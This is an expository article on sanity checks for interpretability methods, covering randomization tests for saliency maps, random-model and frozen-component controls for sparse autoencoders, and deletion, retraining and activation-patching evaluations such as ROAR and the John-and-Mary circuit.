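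These results are compatible with the theory of image recovery, since training changes which patches the convolutional layers let through. A network that has learned to ignore baboons may filter them out early, and guided backpropagation will then leave them out of the map. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, and they did not test whether the same network's map changes with the class being explained, which is where Nie and colleagues had found guided backpropagation weakest. Yona and Greenfeld's broader criticism was that if guided backpropagation and plain gradients both pass on a suitable task, the test may be too weak to distinguish the methods.

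The results also depend on the network's design. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the tests to three systems that find and label objects in photographs. Guided backpropagation did badly on an older detector, Faster R-CNN, but well on EfficientDet-D0. Guided backpropagation blocks negative gradients at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method reduces to the ordinary gradient. A method's pass or fail on one kind of network therefore may not carry over to another.

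### Noisy maps get the best scores

Some researchers used the test to rank methods by how much their maps changed, rather than only to pass or fail them. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed why this is a mistake in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them, including Binder, had helped invent LRP, which does poorly on the test, but readers can check their main arguments without relying on their impartiality.

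One concerns the similarity measure. SSIM contains the factor

(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where A and B are matching patches of the two maps and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that ignores the network and draws random dots would therefore beat any real one. Gradient maps are noisy, so some of their success may come from the noise rather than from their dependence on the weights.

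Another argument is that cascading randomization starts at the top and leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can either, and a faithful map should leave it dark before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential after randomization. Binder and colleagues proved that if a unit's inputs include two equally large groups, one with activations at least ten times as strong as the other, random weights give the weaker group the larger contribution with a probability of only about 3%.

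Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer in such a network, ResNet-34, its logits remained strongly correlated with the original ones. Because the network still behaved much as before, a faithful explanation should have changed little, and a method could improve its test score only by becoming less faithful.

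They also compared the test with a measure of faithfulness on trained networks. They blurred the highest-scoring regions of an image and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order under randomization. This shows that the amount of change under randomization is no substitute for measuring faithfulness. It does not prove that guided backpropagation is more faithful, because blurring mainly removes the fine detail and edges that guided backpropagation highlights, and the ranking in such tests depends on what replaces the original regions, as Picard and colleagues later confirmed.

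Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their smooth version adds noise to the image 50 times and averages the resulting maps before comparing them, so that noise in a method's own maps counts less in its favor. It also randomizes the layers from the bottom up. Gradient methods' results worsened the most, and the largest gap in SSIM between methods on VGG-16 shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34.

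Their efficient version avoids comparing two maps altogether. It measures how complex a map is, using the entropy of its scores (how evenly they spread over the possible values), and calculates

score = (entropy with random weights − entropy with trained weights) / entropy with trained weights

A good method should get a positive score, because a random network has nothing orderly to explain. Under this version, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, contrary to the 2018 result. The theory of Nie and colleagues suggests one possible reason. Guided backpropagation returns the whole image when the weights are random but only parts of it when they are trained, so the random map may well be more complex. In that case, a high score would not mean that the map explains the network's decision.

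The repairs improved the test only modestly. Hedström and colleagues rated how consistently each version responded to small and large disturbances, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across their settings, and the new versions scored between 0.53 and 0.74. In some settings, a map of random scores still ranked above SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or a version of LRP. The maps from all ten real methods changed to some degree after randomization, so all ten, including guided backpropagation, passed a yes-or-no test, but none came close to the ideal score.

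### What a failure rules out and what a pass leaves open

Binder and colleagues accepted the original principle that an explanation should depend on the model's weights. They recommended using the test only to check whether randomization has an effect, not to choose between methods that pass. Researchers studying models' internal components have adopted similar pass-or-fail checks. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) sets two null controls for interpreting neurons and advises against any interpretation if either fails.

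A failure counts against a method only if the randomization changed what the network computes and a correct map could have changed too. The bone X-ray example meets the first condition because all the weights were random. If a map is the same for a trained network and a completely random one, a doctor cannot use it to find out whether the trained network relies on bone or on a tag in the corner. An engineer cannot use it to debug the network, and a researcher cannot use it to learn how images relate to labels. Adebayo and colleagues allowed that such a map could have other uses, because it may still reveal something about the network's architecture.

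Whether a method fails the test also depends on how its scores are displayed. For integrated gradients on images, the signed scores pass but a heatmap of their absolute values fails, so readers can't rely on the familiar outline it shows.

Passing this test shows only that the weights affect the map. A program that used a network's weights to seed a random-number generator and then drew noise would pass with an excellent score, because any change to the weights would produce a completely different map, yet it would explain nothing. Plain gradients are far better than noise, but they can also pass and still miss an important input because of saturation.

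## Testing sparse autoencoders on random models and random directions

In 2023, five years after Adebayo and colleagues introduced the random-model control for saliency maps, researchers at Anthropic ran the same kind of control on a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The concern was that an SAE might produce latents with sensible labels even from a language model that had learned nothing, just as guided backpropagation could outline a bird using an untrained network.

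### How an SAE breaks up an activation

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible reason for such mixtures is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, or particular combination of neurons. This can work if only a few concepts are present at a time.

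An SAE tries to recover these directions. Let x be an activation, a list of n numbers. The SAE has m latents, usually many more than n, and its encoder computes how active each one is:

zⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · (x − b) + cⱼ)

Here eⱼ is the pattern that latent j looks for, cⱼ sets its threshold, and b is a list of constants. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the latents' directions dⱼ:

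x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the following loss, averaged over millions or billions of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using latents, which pushes most of them to zero. Each direction has a fixed length of 1 because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by making its directions longer and its latents' activations smaller, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

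For example, take the activation x = (3, 4), with b = 0 and the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild x exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a sparsity penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the single latent because its penalty is lower. But if the model had formed x from two separate concepts, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), the single latent would be the wrong answer, and the error would not be detectable from the loss.

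The sparsity penalty also makes latents less active than they should be. With λ = 1, the loss for the single latent is (5 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 4.5 rather than 5. Newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps the k most active latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, BatchTopK applies one such limit across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

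In all of these designs, the SAE learns only from activations, not from what the model's later layers do with them. Bricken and colleagues therefore warned that latents could in theory reflect structure in the text alone and play no role in how the model works.

### How auto-interpretability scores work

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to label by hand. Most researchers use a procedure that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023:

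1. Collect passages in which the latent is active, along with its activation on each token.
2. Ask a language model to write a short description of what activates the latent.
3. Give a language model only the description and some new passages, and ask it to predict the latent's activation on each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Cunningham and colleagues list the scores of the first five latents from one of their SAEs. The description "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means the last description was useless for prediction.

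Newer versions use simpler tasks because predicting every activation takes a lot of computation. In detection, the language model picks out the passages that contain tokens that activate the latent. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. Researchers report how well it separates correct from incorrect examples, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

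A latent that responds only to the word "small" can get an excellent score, even though a model can recognise one word without having learned anything. The score also does not depend on whether later layers use the latent.

### The control from 2023

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using an SAE with 4,096 latents. For the control, they shuffled the entries within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which kept the same values but destroyed what the model had learned. They then trained a new SAE on the shuffled model.

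Many of the resulting latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical typesetting, and the researchers could not interpret them convincingly. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure than the text alone would produce.

The automated scores alone did not support this conclusion. An appendix reports that latents from the shuffled model had a higher median score than those from the trained model. Bricken and colleagues attributed this to single-token latents. The shuffled model had more of them, and they responded more consistently to the same token, even when only weakly active. Among the other latents, those from the trained model scored higher, and those from the shuffled model scored about the same as ordinary neurons.

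A human grader also preferred the trained model's latents. Part of their advantage came from the grading scheme, which gave points for sensible effects on the model's output that a shuffled model's latents cannot have.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) write in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that the scores in this experiment discriminated effectively between the trained and random one-layer models. That is true only when the single-token latents are excluded. The overall score failed the control in 2023, and the original researchers reached their conclusion by reading the latents and sorting them into groups.

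### The same control on larger models

Heap and colleagues applied the test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at many layers of each model and compared five versions of it:

- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before training began
- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers, matched in mean and variance to each trained weight matrix
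- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but gave each token a fresh random embedding every time it appeared

The noise control breaks the link between a word and its activations, since "small" produces different numbers each time it appears. A sound scoring procedure should score this control near chance.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and judged the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control's scores stayed near chance. In smaller models, such as the 70-million-parameter one, the random versions scored lower relative to the trained version. The random versions were also generally closer to the trained model than to the noise control on measures of reconstruction.

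SAEs trained on ten times as many tokens behaved similarly, so a lack of training data does not explain the result. Changing the number of latents or how many could be active at once also made little difference. In one check on the 1-billion-parameter model, SAEs with very few latents reconstructed the activations clearly worse, yet their auto-interpretability scores stayed about the same. The score was therefore insensitive to the SAE's quality as well as to whether the model had been trained.

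Researchers often test an SAE by replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. This comparison omits that measure because a random model predicts text very poorly with or without the replacement, so the result would be meaningless.

### Token entropy

The latents themselves looked different. One latent from a random version of the largest model responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". Llama described it as responding to common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives in various contexts.

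To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. Let pₜ be the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t, counted over the passages that activate it most strongly. The entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … )

A latent that responds only to "lat" has an entropy of 0, while one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early to the late layers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was mostly lower and did not rise in the same way.

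Entropy cannot replace the auto-interpretability score, however, because the meaningless latents of the noise control also had high entropy. The two measures are more useful together. In the random models, latents that responded to many tokens generally had poor descriptions. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still fit their descriptions well. Heap and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and the supporting scatter plots cover one model size.

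### Why random models have interpretable latents

One reply to these results is that the SAEs may have been right. A random network still processes real text, and text has structure of its own. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few concepts, x = Dz, where z is a list of concept strengths that are mostly zero and the columns of D are the concepts' directions. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

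Wx = (WD)z

The random model's activations contain the same few concepts as the input, in new directions. An SAE that finds them has described the random model correctly, although the structure came from the input. Heap and colleagues offer this explanation, and they also found that random networks may add to the effect. When they passed random noise through a small random network, an SAE could rebuild the outputs from a few latents more easily than it could rebuild the noise itself.

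This resembles Nie and colleagues' proof that guided backpropagation recovers the input image from a random network. It also resembles Yona and Greenfeld's objection to the saliency tests, that correct explanations of a trained and a random model may look alike. But the reply does not make the score useful to an auditor who wants to know what a model has learned, because the score is equally high for structure in the text.

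A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that interpretability researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks accepted the results but thought the scoring pipeline partly explained them. This account is second-hand, but it fits the 2023 finding that single-token latents inflate the scores.

The paper was first titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. Its later title instead makes a claim about the metrics, which is closer to what the experiments support.

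### Looking for known features in synthetic data

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a real language model represents, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them, in varying strengths. They gave every SAE exactly 3,200 latents and set it to use 20 at a time, although nobody knows the corresponding numbers for a real model.

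They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 0 if the SAE does no better than always outputting the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs every activation perfectly. They measured recovery by the cosine of the angle between each true feature and the most similar latent direction. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

In the easier setting, all true features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (a design with nested sets of latents) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a latent with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

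In the harder setting, some features were far more common than others, as in real text. The designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without recovering the true features, for the same reason that (3, 4) had two exact descriptions. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, many different combinations add up to roughly the same activation. The bias towards common features matters especially for safety, because an auditor may be looking for a feature that is almost never active, such as a response to a rare trigger.

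TopK's success shows that recovery was possible on the task the other designs failed. But that success may depend on choosing k well. A survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, cites another synthetic experiment in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% at k = 20 to 23.4% at k = 50.

The features in this test were also independent of one another, unlike concepts in language. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a benchmark with correlated features. TopK again did best, with an average similarity of 0.64 or 0.83 depending on k. The other designs reached only 0.31 to 0.50, although they explained 77% to 89% of the variance.

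### Random directions inside a trained model

A random-model control tests the SAE on a model stripped of what it has learned. Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomize part of the SAE. In an early comparison of this kind, Cunningham and colleagues (2023) scored SAE latents against random directions and two older statistical methods. The SAE latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers of a small model, but little higher in the last.

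Korznikov and colleagues made the random competitor stronger by letting the rest of the SAE train around it. They used three controls:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions dⱼ stay at their random starting values. The encoder still learns when each latent should be active.
- **Frozen encoder.** The patterns eⱼ stay random, so chance largely determines which texts activate each latent. The thresholds and the directions still learn.
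- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move during training, but each must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value. The encoder learns freely.

They trained these controls and normal SAEs, each with 73,728 latents, on activations from Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. They measured reconstruction and auto-interpretability, and also ran two practical tests. The probing test finds the one latent whose activity best separates two groups of examples, such as positive and negative reviews, and uses it alone to classify new examples. Guessing scores 0.5. The editing test replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

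These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12, averaged over three runs:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on auto-interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

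According to the paper's summary, the controls match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The control's interpretability score is 0.88 in the detailed results. Each comparison uses the control that did best on that measure. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one, so no single control matched the trained SAE on all three measures.

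### How random the controls are

The soft-frozen decoder did best overall, and it is also the control that can learn the most. A similarity of 0.8 to the starting direction corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. This leaves room for a similarity of up to 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to the starting one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the soft-frozen directions can contain a lot of learned information.

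Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction has practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any given true feature. Their calculation doesn't rule out a partial match of 0.6.

They also tried stricter limits, which partly addresses this objection. When each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting direction, its similarity to any direction perpendicular to the start could be at most 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69 and the probing score to 0.64, but the editing score was still 0.68, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE. Normal training may not move the directions very far either. After 5% of training, most of one SAE's directions had barely moved, but it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

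Even the stricter controls use activations from a trained model, which contain what the model has learned. If Gemma represents sentiment strongly, some of 73,728 random latents will correlate with it. A good probing score then shows that the information is easy to find in Gemma, but is only weak evidence that the SAE has isolated it.

Another weakness of the editing score is that it could hardly have separated a good SAE from a useless one on Llama-3-8B. One SAE with a frozen decoder failed completely on that model, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing score of 0.5. Its editing score was still 0.485, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. This is probably because the editing score averages whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that does nothing fails the first part and passes the second, so it scores about 0.5.

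The trained SAEs were, however, significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per comparison, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

Korznikov and colleagues found a similar pattern for TopK SAEs on Gemma and suggested that TopK's advantage on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple setup. This does not follow from their results, because they had argued that these scores do not measure whether an SAE has found the true features. Similar scores therefore cannot show that TopK failed to find them.

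### Evidence that does not depend on the scores

A metric that fails a control can't show whether the method works. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both say that they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not claiming that SAEs find nothing.

A random model could not produce some of the evidence from 2023. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent, and 98% when it was strongly active. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The SAE had no access to the model's outputs during training, so this effect is independent evidence that the model uses the latent's direction. In a second model, trained from a different random start, they found a latent whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the first. But they chose the Arabic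 latent because it was easy to check, so it does not show that a typical latent is as good.

Random-model controls can also work well when researchers know what to look for. In a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, cited by Heap and colleagues, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs because meaningful words are rare in the input, so even a random model passes on something an SAE can find. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in this way.

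### Audits in 2026 and the use of controls

Later audits found problems in other measures. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested one that counts a feature as recovered when some latent's direction is similar enough to the feature's. In a small artificial model with known features, Bal checked each match by intervening on the latent. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents never activated when their feature was present, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained SAE.

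The fault in the good SAE came from pairs of features that point in opposite directions. A similarity measure that ignores sign counts a latent for the first feature as a match for both. But the encoder's ReLU cannot output negative values, so the latent stays at zero when the second feature appears. Researchers could still steer the model along this direction, but a monitor based on the latent would miss the second feature. In a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, only 7 of 83 concepts had a matching latent, and 1 of those 7 latents stayed at zero when its concept appeared. Korznikov and colleagues took sign into account in their synthetic test, so opposite pairs could not have inflated their recovery figures.

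Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, from which Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing tests. It concludes that researchers should stop using two of SAEBench's other measures, and that the rest are noisier and worse at separating good SAEs from bad ones than people had assumed. Small gaps between trained and random SAEs are therefore hard to interpret in either direction.

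Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three frozen controls on the same data, evaluate them on the same measures and repeat the runs where possible. Heap and colleagues call for routine comparisons with random models. The two recommendations cover different risks, since an SAE could beat its frozen controls and still describe only the structure of the text, which a comparison with a random model would reveal.

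It is unclear how many new SAE papers run either control. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies, discuss both as useful checks on apparent interpretability. But in their table of the evidence needed for different claims, the strongest support for a latent's description requires difficult negative examples, counterexamples and comparisons with similar latents, and no random control is listed. Computing time is a weak reason to skip the three frozen controls at this scale, since each SAE on Gemma took about 12 hours on a single GPU and the controls would add a day and a half.

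## Removing parts to test an explanation

A random-model control can reveal that an explanation doesn't depend on what the model has learned, but an explanation that passes this control may still be wrong. To test whether an explanation is correct, researchers usually remove the parts it ranks as most important and measure how much the model's output changes.

### Deleting pixels

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed a deletion test for heatmaps:

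1. Divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank the squares by their heatmap scores.
2. Fill the top-ranked square with random pixel values and record the network's score for the class it had predicted.
3. Continue down the ranking until 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, are gone.
4. Average the fall in the score over all the steps.

If x₀ is the original image, xₖ the image after k squares, f the score and L the number of squares, then

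result = (1/(L + 1)) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)]

Suppose removing two squares, one after the other, lowers the score from 10 to 6 and then to 3. The average drop from the original score, counting the zero drop before any removal, is (0 + 4 + 7)/3, or about 3.7. If removing squares in the order given by a worse ranking lowers the score from 10 to 9 and then to 8, the average is 1.

Samek and colleagues tested 5,040 images from each of three collections and, as a control, also removed squares in random order. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which all five researchers had helped to invent, did best, ahead of the deconvolutional network. Gradient saliency came last, and on one collection it did worse than the random order.

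They partly blamed the network's training for the poor result on that collection. The network had learned from a different set of photographs, so its gradients described its behaviour on images it had not been properly trained to handle. The deletion test has the same problem. Adding 100 squares of coloured noise makes the image strange, so the score may fall even if the missing pixels didn't matter. This problem later led Sundararajan and colleagues to give up on testing attributions by experiment.

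### Retraining after deletion

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with an average colour, and a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was therefore still in the images, and the first network lost about 63 of the 76 percentage points because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

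Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), includes this extra training. For each attribution method, they removed the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels from every training and test image, then trained five new networks from scratch on the modified training images. If the ranking is good, the new networks' accuracy should fall sharply. They compared 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). The controls were a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

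These are the accuracies, in percent, after removing 90% of the pixels. Lower is better for the method:

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7 | 84.5 | 76.7 |
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 | 63.5 |
| Edge detector | 44.3 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 | 66.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.8 | 75.7 | 70.4 |
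| VarGrad | 9.2 | 15.7 | 10.4 |

The three well-known methods did worse than chance on all three datasets, and SmoothGrad was no better. New networks trained on Birdsnap without the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad had ranked highest still reached 65.0% accuracy. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them did far better than the other methods in the table. Like SmoothGrad, VarGrad adds noise to the image many times, but it measures how much each pixel's gradient varies.

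Part of the failure comes from how the test ranked the pixels. Hooker and colleagues kept the signs of the scores, so a pixel with a large negative gradient came last in the ranking. When they squared the scores, the three methods did slightly better than random, which is still a poor result. Gradient saliency maps normally show absolute values, so the table makes them look worse than they are.

ROAR may also favour smooth maps. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that Grad-CAM did well and integrated gradients did poorly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported a similar pattern and suggested that Grad-CAM may have benefited from its smoothness. A slightly weaker method caught up once its maps were smoothed. A retrained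 network can probably fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a large missing region.

The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained network is a different model from the one being explained. Suppose a COVID-19 classifier relies entirely on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray, and a heatmap correctly highlights the tag. Without the tag, a new network can learn to tell the hospitals apart by traces the scanners leave in the image, and it will be almost as accurate as the original. ROAR would then give the heatmap a bad score even though it is faithful to the original classifier.

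Hooker and colleagues acknowledged both the change of model and the problem of duplicate information. They removed pixels in stages because accuracy should drop suddenly once the last copy of some information is gone. They also argued that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels very likely mattered to the original network. But a program that cut out the main object without using the network would also make accuracy fall, and the successful methods did appear to remove whole objects. ROAR measures how much information the removed pixels contained, whether or not the original network used it.

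### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation inside a language model raises the same concern, because later layers may receive activations unlike those in training. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) cites Hooker and colleagues as an earlier warning and addresses the problem by replacing activations with more natural ones. This avoids ROAR's main weakness because it keeps the original model.

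The choice of replacement also determines what the experiment measures. An attention head that helps a model complete the sentence about John and Mary might output 10 whenever a name should come next, plus 2 if the name is "Mary" or minus 2 if it is "John". Its output would then be 12 for a sentence that calls for "Mary".

- Zero ablation replaces the 12 with 0. The change of 12 covers everything the head contributes, including the information that a name should come next.
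- Mean ablation replaces it with the average over sentences with either name, which is 10. The change of 2 is the contribution of knowing that the name is "Mary".
- Resampling ablation replaces it with the output from another sentence. If that sentence calls for "John", the output is 8 and the change of 4 is the effect of having the wrong name.

All three numbers are right, just as integrated gradients gave different but correct answers for different baseline inputs.

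Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that an earlier comparison of three circuit search methods had mixed up two kinds of ablation. The comparison used a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program rather than trained, so its circuit was known. One connection carried only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. The three methods were based on resampling but were judged against the zero-ablation circuit, and none of them fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues judged them against the resampling circuit instead, and adjusted two of the methods to work on connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

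Some researchers instead add random noise to the embeddings of the important words. They then restore one activation at a time from the intact prompt to find which ones bring back the right answer. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts to compare noise with swapping in a similar word, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". With noise, the effect of restoring MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16, which supported an earlier theory that the model recalls facts in its middle layers. With word swaps, the peak was much weaker. Restoring several neighbouring layers at once also exaggerated the peak, typically by at least 20% compared with the sum of the layers' separate effects.

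Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise had disrupted the model's mechanism as well as removing information. On intact sentences about John and Mary, the heads that copy the answer gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Swapping the names preserved this pattern but reversed which name the heads favoured. With noise, the heads divided their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Noise also made one head known to help with the task appear to hurt it. Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative and did not conclude that results from noise were wrong, but they recommended word swaps wherever possible.

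They also advised against measuring the effect as a change in probability. Some heads lower the score of the correct name. If a swap has already reduced that name's probability to 0.03, restoring such a head can lower it by at most another 0.03. Using probability, the experiment missed one of the two heads of this kind. The difference between the two names' logits has no such lower limit.

### The circuit for John and Mary

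The heads in these experiments came from a circuit described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The paper studied how GPT-2 Small finds the right name for sentences like the one about John and Mary. The circuit had 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

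Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, and the logit difference between the names fell by only 5% because eight other heads compensated. In the intact model, these backup heads behaved in various ways, and some did not favour the correct name. An ablation that hardly changes the output therefore doesn't show that the removed part did nothing in the intact model.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But in 2023, McGrath and colleagues found the same phenomenon, which they named the hydra effect, in models trained without dropout.

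Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria, partly because of the backup heads. Let F be the average logit difference between the correct and the wrong name, M the full model, C the circuit, and K a set of parts to remove.

- **Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. This is a narrower meaning of the word than Jacovi and Goldberg's, because it compares only outputs.
- **Completeness** requires |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| to be small for every set K of parts in the circuit.
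- **Minimality** requires that, for each part, there is some set K such that removing the part as well as K makes a clear difference.

Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which can do the task alone. A circuit containing only one is faithful but not complete, because removing that mechanism leaves the circuit unable to do the task, while the model can still do it with the other. A circuit containing both is complete. It also counts as minimal because, although removing either mechanism alone has no effect, removing it after the other does.

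The full model's logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, or 87% of the full model's. Each head passed the minimality test with an effect of at least 1% of the original difference. The completeness results were less convincing, because although the scores were good for random sets of heads and for whole groups, a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference.

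Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the correct name's score. Its output was even closer to the full model's, with a gap of only 0.1, but it was easier to prove incomplete. Choosing between the two circuits by faithfulness alone would therefore have meant picking the worse explanation.

### How much the scores depend on the method

The 87% comes from one combination of choices. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, removed whole heads instead of connections, and distinguished between positions in the sentence. Miller and colleagues varied these choices. When they ablated connections, which matches the original description of the circuit more closely, the typical score rose well above 100%. Other combinations gave scores below zero, which means the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one. Miller and colleagues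 also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging across sentences comes before or after the percentage is computed. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they computed the percentages first.

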